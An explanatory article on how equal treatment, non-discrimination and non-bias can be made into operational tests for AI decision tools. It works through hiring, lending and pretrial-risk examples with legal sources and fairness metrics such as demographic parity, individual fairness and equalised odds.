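# Defining equal treatment, non-discrimination and non-bias precisely enough to build AI systems to them

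## What the three terms ask for, and how they come apart

Equal treatment, non-discrimination and non-bias are three demands that legislators, companies and professional bodies make of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, chiefly those that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a welfare benefit or release on bail. Before engineers can build a system to meet these demands, somebody has to write an operational test that states what to compare, how to measure it and what result counts as failure. Legislation rarely contains such a test. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that it classes as high-risk to examine their data for possible biases and take appropriate measures. For the uses listed in its third annex, which include hiring, this duty applies from 2 December 2027. The Act does not specify how to measure bias. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues point out in *Rethinking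 Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) that this choice falls to providers, standards bodies and ultimately whoever interprets EU non-discrimination law.

Many writers do not distinguish between the three terms. Birhane's encyclopedia entry *Algorithmic Bias* (2026) applies its title term to outcomes that are "prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate, or otherwise disparate" by race, gender or other attributes. That definition is reasonable for marking out a field of research, but it would not work as a specification, because a system can be inaccurate without being unjust, and its results can differ between groups even when they are accurate.

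### What each term compares

Equal treatment means deciding cases that are alike in the relevant respects in the same way. The chapter *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who divided this idea into a constant precept, "Treat like cases alike", and a varying criterion that determines which cases are alike for a given purpose. The precept gives no guidance until someone supplies the criterion. The chapter describes an automatic system that gives the same fine to everyone who breaks the speed limit, including politicians and a driver rushing to visit a sick relative in hospital. Whether that driver's case is like the others depends on whether the reason for speeding is a relevant difference, and applying the rule more consistently will not settle that.

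Non-discrimination means not putting people at an unjustified disadvantage connected with a protected characteristic, which is a trait such as sex, race, age or disability on which the law restricts differences in treatment. The comparison is between a protected group, or a member of one, and other people. A precise definition must specify the trait, the type of disadvantage and when that disadvantage is justified. Discrimination takes two main forms in EU law. Direct discrimination is treating a person less favourably than others in a comparable situation on the basis of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination is applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without objective justification. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithms in Risk Assessment* (Bruggeman, Paron Trivellato and colleagues, 2023), a handbook written for the European Labour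 Authority, illustrates both with police recruitment. A force that accepts only male candidates discriminates directly. A minimum height of 170 cm applies to all candidates but excludes more women than men, so it is indirect discrimination unless the force can justify it.

The standard philosophical accounts of discrimination also require the group to be socially salient, meaning that membership significantly shapes how people deal with one another in important settings. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025) reviews these accounts. On this view, a tool that rejected everyone whose surname begins with K would be unfair but would not discriminate. Some recent writers drop the condition. An engineer working to a company's ethics code may have to decide whether to require social salience, but one working to a statute does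 not, since the statute lists the grounds.

Non-bias means not departing systematically from the standard that an output ought to match. Errors that scatter randomly around the right value are not bias. Judging whether something is biased doesn't require comparing one person with another. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms heavy for everybody is biased, even though it treats its users equally and discriminates against nobody.

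How much more the word should exclude is disputed. The philosophers David Danks and Alex London define bias as deviation from a standard. Waters and Honenberger (2025) object in *AI Biases as Asymmetries* that any crime would then be a bias, since it deviates from the standard of legal behaviour. They prefer the philosopher Thomas Kelly's account of bias as "a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness", typically a norm that requires some kind of symmetry. *Bias*, a critical review of Kelly's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives the counterexample of a basketball referee who misapplies one rule in the same way against both teams. The referee systematically departs from the rules but favours neither team, and the reviewer finds it more natural to call this referee incompetent than biased. Statisticians would side with Kelly, as they would about the bathroom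 scale. A specification can avoid the dispute by stating whether an error that affects everyone equally counts as a failure.

Waters and Honenberger recommend that anyone who calls a system biased state which standard it violates and whether the violation is bad in that setting. Sometimes no agreed standard exists. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) includes the example of what counts as a "real name", which has no universal answer. A system that accepts some names and rejects others therefore reflects a position on that question, and calling it biased means nothing until someone defends a standard for names.

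| Term | What it compares | What has to be settled first |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | One case with another | Which differences between cases count |
| Non-discrimination | A protected group, or a member of it, with other people | A ground, a disadvantage and a rule on justification |
| Non-bias | An output with a standard | The standard |

### A hiring tool that passes one test and fails another

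Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications from group A and 1,000 from group B, such as men and women or two ethnic groups. A screening tool receives each applicant's record of qualifications, work history and test results, but not their group membership. From the record it computes a score for how likely the applicant is to be suitable, and it shortlists everyone whose score reaches a threshold the employer has chosen.

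To check the tool, the employer needs a label, which is the recorded outcome that engineers use to train or test a system, such as a repaid loan or a manager's rating. In this example, each of the 2,000 people is labelled "suitable" or "unsuitable" in the employer's file. Employers seldom have such a label for people they turned away, but the example assumes a complete file. In the file, 400 people in group A and 200 in group B are labelled suitable. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome in question, so the base rates are 40% for group A and 20% for group B.

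Each applicant now has a prediction from the tool and a label from the file, which together place them in one of four cells. A true positive is an applicant who is shortlisted by the tool and labelled suitable in the file. A false positive is shortlisted but labelled unsuitable. A false negative is rejected but labelled suitable, and a true negative is rejected and labelled unsuitable.

| | Group A | Group B |
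|---|---|---|
| Suitable, shortlisted (true positives) | 300 | 150 |
| Suitable, rejected (false negatives) | 100 | 50 |
| Unsuitable, shortlisted (false positives) | 75 | 100 |
| Unsuitable, rejected (true negatives) | 525 | 700 |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Base rate | 40% | 20% |
| Selection rate | 37.5% | 25% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. It is 37.5% in group A (375 out of 1,000) and 25% in group B (250 out of 1,000). The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool wrongly predicts will have it. It is 12.5% in both groups (75 out of 600 in A and 100 out of 800 in B). The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool wrongly predicts will not have it. It is 25% in both groups (100 out of 400 in A and 50 out of 200 in B).

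The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate by dividing by everyone with a positive prediction, but that gives what statisticians call the false discovery rate. For the hiring tool, this is 20% in group A (75 out of 375) and 40% in group B (100 out of 250). Using the wrong denominator would therefore make two equal false positive rates appear to differ by a factor of two.

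If the tool makes mistakes at the same rates in both groups, where does the gap in selection come from? Write *b* for a group's base rate. The tool shortlists 75% of suitable people and 12.5% of unsuitable people, so

selection rate = 0.75 × *b* + 0.125 × (1 − *b*) = 0.125 + 0.625 × *b*.

This gives 37.5% when *b* = 0.4 and 25% when *b* = 0.2. The whole gap comes from the difference in recorded base rates.

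The tool applies one scoring formula and one threshold to everyone and has no access to group membership, so two applicants with identical records get the same verdict. If applicants are alike only when their records are identical, the tool treats them equally. Someone who thinks a career break for childcare should make no difference would count some applicants with different records as alike, and might find that the tool treats them differently.

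The tool may breach non-discrimination, because a member of group B has two-thirds of the chance that a member of group A has. If the groups differ by a protected characteristic, there is both a protected ground and a disadvantage, so whether the tool is in breach depends on whether its use can be justified. *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes a bank that discovers during testing that its credit model tends to give women lower scores. The ICO says the model appears discriminatory but may still be lawful if the bank can show that using it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The ICO also warns that deleting sex from the data may not remove the gap, because other features act as proxies, which carry information about the deleted trait. In a sector where more women work part-time, a model that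 uses working hours to recommend redundancies may discriminate by sex even if it never receives sex as an input.

Whether the tool is biased depends on whether the file correctly records who is suitable. If group B really has 200 suitable people, the tool's error rate for suitable people is the same in both groups, and so is its error rate for unsuitable people. If the people who filled in the file overlooked good candidates in group B, the tool is reproducing their mistakes, and its equal error rates are weak evidence that it is unbiased. We can't tell from the table which is the case, because every figure in it is calculated on the assumption that the labels are correct.

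Even if the file correctly records who is suitable, someone still has to decide how to judge whether the tool favours one group. The tool shortlists 375 people from group A, where the file lists 400 as suitable, and 250 from group B, where it lists 200. Someone who wanted each group's share of places to match its share of suitable people would say that the tool favours group B, even though group B has the lower selection rate.

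### Bias, discrimination and equality in official texts

Official bodies distinguish the terms, but in different ways. The handbook by Bruggeman and colleagues, which gives their own views and not the position of the European Labour Authority, treats bias as a much broader concept than discrimination. Bias covers systematic errors of every kind, whether statistical, cognitive, societal or institutional, and in debates about fairness it extends to any disadvantage that people might consider morally wrong. Discrimination in the legal sense covers only unjustified treatment or disadvantage that affects legally protected categories of people. A bias is unlawful under the EU directives only if it involves a protected ground, arises in a field that the directives cover, such as employment, and amounts to direct or indirect discrimination. An inspection tool that overrates the risk of every small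 firm has a bias that inspectors would want to correct, but firm size by itself is not a protected ground.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC use "bias" even more broadly. Their *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021) defines it as any "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups", and separately defines statistical bias as a consistent offset from a true value. Under the general definition, the hiring tool is biased simply because it treats people with good records differently from people with poor ones, and every working classifier is biased in the same way. ISO/IEC accept this and direct their advice at "unwanted" bias, while they keep the word "fairness" for effects on people. In their sense, a university that favours applicants with relevant qualifications is biased but can be fair, while a policy of rejecting every candidate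 is unbiased, though qualified candidates would call it unfair. No working classifier can meet a contract that cites this document and requires a system "free of bias", unless the contract also states which differences are unwanted.

Sources also disagree, more subtly, about whether discrimination has to come from bias. The ICO uses "discrimination" for the adverse effects that result from bias, so bias is its source by definition. Grazioso and colleagues call bias a possible cause of discrimination, which fits the hiring tool better. Even if the file is right and the error rates are equal, Group B still has the lower selection rate. If the employer could have used an equally good method with a smaller gap, a court might well find the disadvantage unjustified. In the other direction, *Fairness Across Fields* (2026), a review of 45 papers on fairness in software engineering, found that the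 literature often treats bias as a condition that need not lead to discrimination.

"Equality" usually names a larger aim than any of the three terms. In *The Digital Equality Turn in the EU*, Mezei and Träger reserve "non-discrimination" for the EU directives and case law that prohibit unequal treatment on protected grounds. They use "equality" for a broader approach to governance that extends beyond the formal scope of non-discrimination law, and they see this approach in the AI Act and the EU's laws on digital platforms. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1* (2026) likewise has separate parts on promoting equality and preventing discrimination. It asks governments to prevent and compensate for disadvantages and to help people participate fully in society, for example through positive action (measures that favour a disadvantaged group). An employer could comply with a ban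 on discrimination without doing any of this. An engineer who reads "equality" as "identical treatment" could build a system that blocks the measures the policy intended.

### What an operational test has to state

Since the words shift so much from text to text, a specification is safer if it spells out the test behind them. Any such test has five parts:

1. The people or cases to compare: all applicants from group A and all from group B, say, or pairs of applicants with matching records.
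2. The quantity to measure, such as a selection rate, an error rate or a single verdict.
3. What to measure it against: the other group's figure, the other applicant's verdict, or the label.
4. The tolerance, which is the largest difference that still passes.
5. The exceptions, which are the differences that the test excuses.

Lawyers argue over much the same questions. According to *Bias and Discrimination in AI* (2021), a survey across computer science, law and social research, discrimination trials mainly concern which populations to compare, which measure of under-representation to use, and how large a difference counts as initial evidence of discrimination.

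The tolerance tends to get less care than it deserves, and American practice has two rules that could set it. Under the four-fifths rule, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission issued in 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths of the other group's rate can serve as initial evidence of adverse impact. The hiring tool fails this test, since 25 divided by 37.5 is about 0.67. Under the Castaneda rule, the number of people selected from the protected group should not fall more than three standard deviations below the number expected from random selection. The tool shortlists 625 people, so random selection from two equal groups would give about 312 from group B. Treating each place as a coin toss gives a standard deviation of √(625 × ½ × ½) = 12.5. The actual number, 250, is five standard deviations below the expected number, so the tool fails this test too.

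The two rules can give different results when the applicant pool is smaller. With 40 applicants in each group and the same selection rates, the tool shortlists 15 from A and 10 from B. The ratio is still 0.67, so the tool fails the four-fifths rule. But random selection would give an average of 12.5 from group B with a standard deviation of 2.5, so the shortfall is only one standard deviation and the tool easily passes under Castaneda. The results differ because the four-fifths rule measures the size of the gap, while Castaneda measures how unlikely the gap would be by chance. The EU has set no strict threshold of either kind.

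Exceptions can change the result even more. Engineers implement them with control variables, which are features they regard as legitimate reasons for different outcomes, and compare people only within the classes these features define. Suppose 600 applicants in group A and 200 in group B hold a professional certificate, and the tool shortlists 300 and 100 of them respectively. Among applicants without the certificate, it shortlists 75 of 400 in group A and 150 of 800 in group B. The totals are still 375 and 250, but the tool shortlists half of the certificate holders and 18.75% of the other applicants in each group, so a test that makes an exception for the certificate finds no gap.

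Grazioso and colleagues compare the choice of a control variable to objective justification in the law on indirect discrimination, because whether the exception is a good one depends on a judgement about what ought to count, which cannot be settled statistically. They add that a control variable may itself be a proxy for the protected ground, in which case the comparison may mask a disparity. For example, if the certificate comes only from colleges that few members of group B could attend, sorting applicants by certificate removes the gap from the report, even though group B still gets 250 places to group A's 375.

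## Equal treatment as the same rule for like cases

On this view, a decision is fair when the same rule applies to everyone and gives the same result to people who are alike in the relevant respects. Group totals do not matter, so the hiring tool that shortlists 37.5% of group A and 25% of group B could be fair if its scoring formula counts all the relevant factors and no others.

Lawyers trace the idea to Aristotle, who held that likes should be treated alike and unlikes unalike. Grazioso and colleagues note that H. L. A. Hart placed the precept about like cases at the core of the idea of justice. Aristotle's formula can require unequal results. If merit earns a share, someone with twice the merit should get twice the share. Waldron (1991), in *The Substance of Equality*, gives the example of a proposal to count graduates' votes double because graduates supposedly know more about public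 affairs. The proposal's defenders can say they apply one test to every voter.

The modern legal name for this view is formal equality. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, connect it with the EU's ban on direct discrimination. They also describe its best-known gap, which is that it allows the police height rule because the rule treats short men and short women the same.

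Engineers have tried to turn this view into a practical test by removing the protected characteristic, by applying one threshold to everyone, and by limiting how much outcomes may differ between two similar people. These tests can contradict one another, even though they sound like versions of one idea.

### Removing the protected characteristic

The simplest test is blindness. The engineer deletes sex or race from the inputs and requires that two people whose remaining features match get the same decision. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this anti-classification and write it as

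*d*(*x*) = *d*(*x*′) whenever *x*ᵤ = *x*′ᵤ,

where *d* is the decision, *x* and *x*′ are two people's full records, and the subscript *u* marks the unprotected part of a record. An inspector can check compliance by reading the list of inputs, which no doubt explains some of the test's appeal.

Deleting group membership from the data fails when proxies for it remain. Suppose a bank's loan officers used to approve 60% of applicants from group A and 30% from group B, choosing at random within each group. The bank trains a model on their decisions, deleting group membership but keeping each applicant's district, which can act as a proxy.

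| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants from group A | 800 | 200 |
| Applicants from group B | 200 | 800 |
| Past approvals, group A | 480 | 120 |
| Past approvals, group B | 60 | 240 |
| Past approval rate | 54% | 36% |

The model learns that northern applicants have a 54% chance of approval and southern applicants a 36% chance. If it approves everyone whose chance is above 50%, it accepts every northern applicant and no southern ones, which means 80% of group A and 20% of group B. The gap between the groups was 30 percentage points under the officers and is 60 under the blind model. If group membership had been among its inputs, the same model would have approved all of group A and none of group B. Deleting group membership therefore narrowed the model's gap from 100 points to 60, which is still twice the officers' gap.

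A rule that deletes proxies too has to define them, which is difficult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares several definitions. One counts a feature as a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected trait. The district in the bank example qualifies, since the officers never looked at it. A real postcode usually doesn't, because it also carries information about income. Another definition relies on the strength of the correlation, which requires a cut-off and a choice of which direction to measure, since nearly all graduates of a women's college are women but very few women are graduates of one. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that almost every feature in common predictive models correlates with some protected trait, and that people regard many of these features, such as education in hiring, as legitimate.

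Deleting only the strong proxies leaves the weak ones, which a model can combine. If five features each match a person's group 80% of the time, with independent errors, a guess based on the majority of them is right about 94% of the time. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) calls this redundant encoding and doubts that deleting a few fields from someone's Facebook profile would hide that person's sexual orientation. It cites an earlier study that used the stated preferences of a man's male friends to predict whether he was interested in men.

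Blindness can also harm the people it is meant to protect. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use, scores defendants' risk of reoffending without regard to sex. In data from Broward County, Florida, Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women who scored seven reoffended less than half the time, compared with more than 60% of the time for men with the same score. Women who scored seven were about as risky as men who scored five. A judge who applied one cut-off to these scores would jail some women while releasing men who posed a greater risk. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women for this reason, and its Supreme Court approved the practice in 2016.

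### One threshold for everyone

Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using protected characteristics where they improve the estimate, and then apply a common threshold so that equally risky people are treated the same. A man and a woman with otherwise identical records might then get different decisions, which blindness forbids. Either rule can be described as treating like cases alike, depending on whether "like" means having similar records or similar risk.

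Their argument for one threshold starts from costs and benefits. Let *c* be the cost of detaining a defendant before trial, *b* the value of preventing a crime, and *r* the probability that this defendant will commit one if released. Detention has an expected benefit of *r* × *b*, so it is worth its cost when

*r* ≥ *c* / *b*.

If the benefit of preventing a crime is twice the harm of detention, the threshold is 50%. The formula does not include the defendant's group. A judge who raised the threshold for one group would release people whose detention would do more good than harm, and lowering it would mean detaining people when the harm outweighs the benefit. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) points out that the common threshold is also the best one for each group separately, if the score is close to the true probability.

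The derivation holds only if *c* and *b* are the same for everyone. Corbett-Davies and Goel concede that, hypothetically, detaining black defendants might harm society more than detaining white ones, and the same reasoning could then justify separate thresholds for each group. They list other complications, such as a lender with too little money for all the qualified borrowers, or decisions whose value depends on what happens to other people.

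Applying a common threshold also doesn't correct errors in the risk estimate. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, a model that predicts arrests will overstate that group's risk of offending. A lender can also deliberately leave information out of the estimate. Suppose half the residents of a district have steady incomes and default on 5% of their loans, while the other half default on 35%. A bank that looks only at the district assigns everyone a risk of 20%, which is correct on average. If it refuses anyone above 15%, it applies the same rule to everyone but turns away every creditworthy resident. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, the illegal American practice of denying credit to whole neighbourhoods, often because the residents were black. To rule it out, a specification has to define both the threshold and the information the estimate must use.

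Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) put more weight on consequences in the paper's journal version, which has the same title. They contrast diabetes screening, where people broadly agree on the value of a good decision, with college admissions, where people disagree about how to balance academic preparation against diversity. In cases like admissions, they recommend debating such trade-offs openly. They also show that popular formal definitions of fairness, including some that limit the influence of protected characteristics, can lead a college to admit a class that is both less diverse and less prepared than it could have admitted under another policy.

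### A limit on how differently two people may fare

Dwork and colleagues proposed a test that deals with degrees of likeness. Their definition, known as individual fairness, restricts the gap between two people's prospects according to how different the people are:

*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *L* × *d*(*x*, *y*).

Here *x* and *y* are two people, and *M*(*x*) is *x*'s chance of each outcome, such as a 70% chance of an interview. *D* is the distance between the two people's sets of chances, which for a yes-or-no decision can be the difference in probability. *d* is how different the two people are for the purpose at hand. Dwork and colleagues set the constant *L* to 1 and leave the scaling to *d*, since doubling *L* has the same effect as doubling every value of *d*.

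Ben and Anna apply for an accounting job. Ben scored 80 on a skills test and has worked for ten years without a break. Anna scored 78 and has seven years of experience, because she spent three years raising children. The employer's tool gives Ben a 70% chance of an interview and Anna 45%, a difference of 0.25. One manager proposes a distance measure that adds 0.01 for each test point and 0.1 for each year of experience by which two applicants differ. A colleague proposes counting only the test points.

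| Distance measure | Distance between Anna and Ben | Difference in their chances | Verdict with *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score and years worked | 0.02 + 0.30 = 0.32 | 0.25 | Pass |
| Test score only | 0.02 | 0.25 | Fail |

The tool and the applicants are the same in both rows. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) runs this kind of check on every pair in a sample of job applicants, and suggests that the distance could include education and experience. But the choice between the two managers' measures depends on whether three years away from work should count against an applicant, which the formula cannot determine.

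The formula sets only an upper limit on how much applicants' chances may differ. An employer who gave every applicant the same 10% chance in a lottery would pass under any distance measure, so the formula covers only the first half of Aristotle's maxim. Dwork and colleagues deal with this by letting the employer assign a loss to each possible decision. An algorithm then searches for the set of chances with the lowest expected loss that stays within the limits.

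A sharp threshold violates the limit. Suppose *d* is the difference in estimated risk, and a judge releases a defendant at 49.9% and detains one at 50.1%. The defendants are 0.002 apart and their outcomes differ by 1, so the rule fails unless *L* is at least 500. With *L* = 10, the chance of detention would have to rise from 0 to 1 over at least ten percentage points of risk, and a random draw would decide whether some defendants were detained. Dwork and colleagues accept random draws as part of the method, but courts might be less willing to accept them.

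Individual fairness does limit differences between groups to some extent. The members of two equally large groups can be paired so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. Dwork and colleagues prove, in effect, that with *L* = 1 the groups' selection rates cannot differ by more than that average. If the average is 0.05, the gap is at most five percentage points. If the measure puts the groups far apart, the bound allows a large gap.

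So nearly everything depends on *d*. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it, and that it should be public and open to revision. They say that justifying the assumption that *d* is available is one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. Experts could judge some pairs of people directly, but *n* people form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or nearly two million for the hiring tool's 2,000 applicants. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) considers asking a panel about a small sample of pairs instead. A sample cannot guarantee that the limit holds for every pair, so the paper offers a weaker guarantee.

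Dwork and colleagues also allow for deliberately adjusted measures of similarity. Someone who believes that one group has had fewer chances to develop its abilities might count its strongest members as similar to the strongest members of the other group, even if their test scores are far apart. One person could see this as correcting for disadvantage and another as a breach of equal treatment, but it would satisfy the formula either way.

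### Is the maxim empty?

Westen (1982), in *The Empty Idea of Equality*, went further than Hart's point that the precept needs a criterion. He argued that the precept of treating likes alike has lasted for thousands of years because it has no content. Burton (1982), in *Comment on "Empty Ideas"*, sets out Westen's reasoning before attacking it. If "alike" means alike in every respect, the precept applies to nobody, because no two people are identical, and if it means alike in some respect, everyone must get the same treatment, because any two people have something in common. "Alike" must therefore mean alike in the respects that matter morally, and only a standard for who should get what can identify those respects. But anyone who has that standard can apply it to each person directly, without comparing people. Westen concluded that lawyers and moralists should stop using equality to explain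 their judgements.

By this argument, Anna has received her due if the employer's standard rightly counts unbroken years. If those years should not count, the tool has misapplied the right standard to her, and it would have done so even if Ben had never applied.

Chemerinsky (1983), in *In Defense of Equality*, replied that Westen had proved only that equality is insufficient, which nobody doubted. He argued that equality is still necessary, because no other concept gives us a reason to care whether people are treated differently. Burton replied that rules are as empty as equality in Westen's sense, because they can't be applied on their own either. If that makes equality useless, it makes rules useless too. For example, the American constitution protects "freedom of speech", but those words don't settle whether someone may hang the state governor in effigy. A court has to judge whether the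 act is more like a speech criticising the governor or more like an assault.

Waldron accepts much of Westen's case, including that people can defend almost any policy as equal, even the police height rule, and that the real argument is usually about which principle to apply. But he disagrees with Westen about how people choose that principle, because he thinks they often appeal to the equal worth of human beings or to a right to equal concern and respect. A critic of the height rule, for example, can say that whoever wrote it gave women's interests less weight than men's.

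Westen's main point holds for a specification. Nobody can test the requirement "treat like applicants alike", even when it is written as a formula, until *d* is defined. But Burton's reply is especially strong for machine learning, because a trained model often has no written standard behind it. The employer may have no independent way to work out what chance Anna deserves, but comparing her with Ben at least exposes a difference that someone has to explain, which is roughly Chemerinsky's point.

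### The same maxim on both sides of a dispute

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. The developer answered that its scores predicted reoffending equally well for both groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia observes that both sides can appeal to treating like cases alike.

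As a simplified example, suppose a tool sorts defendants into a high-risk class, of whom 60% would reoffend if released, and a low-risk class, of whom 20% would. These percentages hold for both groups, and the judge detains everyone in the high-risk class.

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, detained | 500 | 200 |
| Low risk, released | 500 | 800 |
| Would not reoffend | 600 | 720 |
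| Would not reoffend, but detained | 200 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 33% | 11% |

The judge has treated like cases alike if they are defendants with the same estimated risk, but not if they are defendants who would not have reoffended. A 60% risk leads to detention in either group, but a defendant who would not have reoffended faces a one-in-three chance of jail in group X and a one-in-nine chance in group Y.

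The judge would need different thresholds for black and white defendants to equalise the false positive rates of a tool like this one. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against requiring equal rates because some white defendants would go to jail at scores at which black defendants went free. The paper then imagines using the same scores to give a cash benefit to people at high risk. Equal false positive rates would now require black defendants to reach a higher score than white defendants to get the money.

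The hiring tool, by contrast, has equal error rates for both groups, so it treats suitable applicants alike and unsuitable applicants alike. But a shortlisted applicant from group A is more likely to be suitable than one from group B.

Treating cases as alike when their estimated risk is equal has one practical advantage: a judge can know the estimate when deciding. Nobody yet knows who will reoffend, so no judge can follow a rule that depends on it. This is a reason to instruct decision-makers to treat people of equal risk alike. It is a weaker reason to audit their decisions by that standard afterwards, and it does little to answer a complaint from the 200 people in group X who are in jail but would not have reoffended.

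### What a builder can use, and what is missing

For a builder, the most useful part of this view is a test that needs only two cases and no label for the correct result. If two files match in every respect that the specification counts but get different results, at least one result is wrong, even if the tester can't tell which. Most classifiers give identical outputs for identical inputs, so the failures to look for are subtler, such as a reworded CV that scores lower or an update in March that changes the result for a file from January. Paired tests of language models use the same comparison, and counterfactual fairness compares a person with the person they would have been in another group.

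It also gives a rejected applicant a clear complaint. Anna can point to Ben and ask which difference between them explains the result, whereas she could not learn from a gap in selection rates whether she herself had been wronged. Weerts and colleagues note that EU law allows a claimant in a direct discrimination case to construct a hypothetical comparator when no suitable real one exists.

Someone must still tell the builder which differences count and how much. A common threshold also requires deciding how bad each kind of mistake is and which outcome is worth predicting. Past decisions are a poor source for any of this. If managers at Anna's firm have always marked people down for career breaks, breaks will predict rejection in the data, and an engineer who derives the distance measure from that data will conclude that Anna and Ben are far apart.

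## Non-discrimination as parity between groups

Comparing Anna with Ben may expose one unexplained difference, but it cannot show whether the employer's tool tends to put women at a disadvantage. A pattern across thousands of applicants is harder to explain innocently than a single rejection, and a tool can produce such a pattern without receiving anybody's sex and without anybody intending it. Many computer scientists therefore treat non-discrimination as a requirement that some rate, such as the share of applicants who are shortlisted, be the same for each group.

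Parity between groups is appealing partly because outsiders can check it. An auditor needs only each person's group, the tool's prediction and the label. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call such tests "oblivious" because they ignore how the tool works. Auditors often have no other option when the developer keeps the formula secret. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, add that these tests need no assumptions about the population, whereas treating similar people similarly requires somebody to supply a measure of similarity.

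Grazioso and colleagues follow the computer scientists Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan in sorting the measures into three families: independence, separation and sufficiency. In the formulas below, *A* is a person's group, *Y* is the label (1 if suitable) and *Ŷ* is the prediction (1 if shortlisted). *P* is a share of people, and the vertical bar means "among", so *P*(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = *a*) is the share of group *a* that the tool shortlists.

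### Independence: equal selection rates

Independence requires predictions to be unrelated to group membership. For a yes-or-no decision this is demographic parity, also known as statistical parity:

*P*(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = *a*) = *P*(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = *b*).

The hiring tool fails because it shortlists 37.5% of group A and 25% of group B. It also fails the four-fifths rule, a looser version that requires the lower rate to be at least 0.8 times the higher one. Here the ratio is 0.67, and the tool would have to shortlist 300 people from group B instead of 250 to pass.

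A ratio and a difference can rank the same gaps in opposite orders. Selection rates of 1.5% and 1% fail the four-fifths rule although they differ by half a percentage point, while rates of 72% and 60% pass although they differ by 12 points. The result also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. The hiring tool rejects 62.5% of group A and 75% of group B, a ratio of 0.83, so it would pass if the auditor applied the four-fifths threshold to rejections.

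Independence is the only one of the three families that doesn't need labels, so an auditor can use it when labels are missing or unreliable. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, describe its use in the Netherlands, where the national human rights institute recommends it for assessing risk profiling. The Dutch test is whether each group's share of the people selected matches its share of the population. Bargh and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to demographic parity. In the hiring example, group B makes up half the applicants but 40% of the shortlist, so the shares don't match.

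Hardt and colleagues make two objections to demographic parity. First, an employer could choose carefully in group A and at random in group B, and would still pass as long as the percentages matched. This can happen without malice if the tool has little data about group B. Second, demographic parity can rule out a tool that makes no mistakes. A perfect hiring tool would shortlist the 400 suitable people in group A and the 200 in group B, for a ratio of 0.5. The real tool gets closer to passing the four-fifths rule only because it makes errors.

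The second objection won't persuade someone who distrusts the labels, since the perfect tool is perfect only in matching the employer's file. Grazioso and colleagues call independence "non-conservative" because it usually forces a change in the existing distribution of outcomes, whereas a tool that reproduces the labels exactly always satisfies the other two families. Whether that change is desirable depends on the decision. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, finds demographic parity well suited to jobs and university places but hard to justify for predictions of reoffending. Doctors would not want a diagnostic tool to report a disease equally often in men and women if one sex has it more often.

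### Separation: equal error rates

Separation compares people who have the same label. Among suitable applicants, the chance of being shortlisted should not depend on group, and the same should hold among unsuitable applicants:

*P*(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *A* = *a*) = *P*(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *A* = *b*), for *y* = 1 and for *y* = 0.

Hardt and colleagues named this requirement equalised odds. It amounts to equal false negative rates (FNR, here the share of suitable people rejected) and equal false positive rates (FPR, the share of unsuitable people shortlisted). The hiring tool has an FNR of 25% and an FPR of 12.5% in both groups, so it satisfies equalised odds.

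Equal opportunity is a weaker requirement that covers only people who have the favourable label. For a lender, it means that customers who would repay must have the same chance of a loan whatever their group, but it does not restrict how the lender treats those who would default.

The case for separation starts from the idea that a tool's mistakes should not fall more heavily on one group. Separation rules out a model that works well only for the majority but allows a perfectly accurate one. Hardt and colleagues also argue that equalised odds gives those who can improve a model a reason to do so. If a lender's data predict poorly for a minority, creditworthy members of that minority would normally bear the burden of the uncertainty. Under equalised odds the lender loses profit instead, and can recover it by collecting better data.

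They also show how to adjust a finished tool without retraining it. Suppose another tool shortlists 80% of the suitable people in group A but only 60% in group B, and 10% of the unsuitable people in both. An engineer could drop a quarter of group A's shortlist at random, so that suitable people in either group would have a 60% chance of being shortlisted. That achieves equal opportunity but not equalised odds, because group A's false positive rate falls to 7.5% while group B's stays at 10%. It also rejects suitable people the tool had found. If the tool produces scores, the engineer can instead set a different threshold for each group, which usually loses fewer of them. Either adjustment requires knowing each applicant's group when the decision is made.

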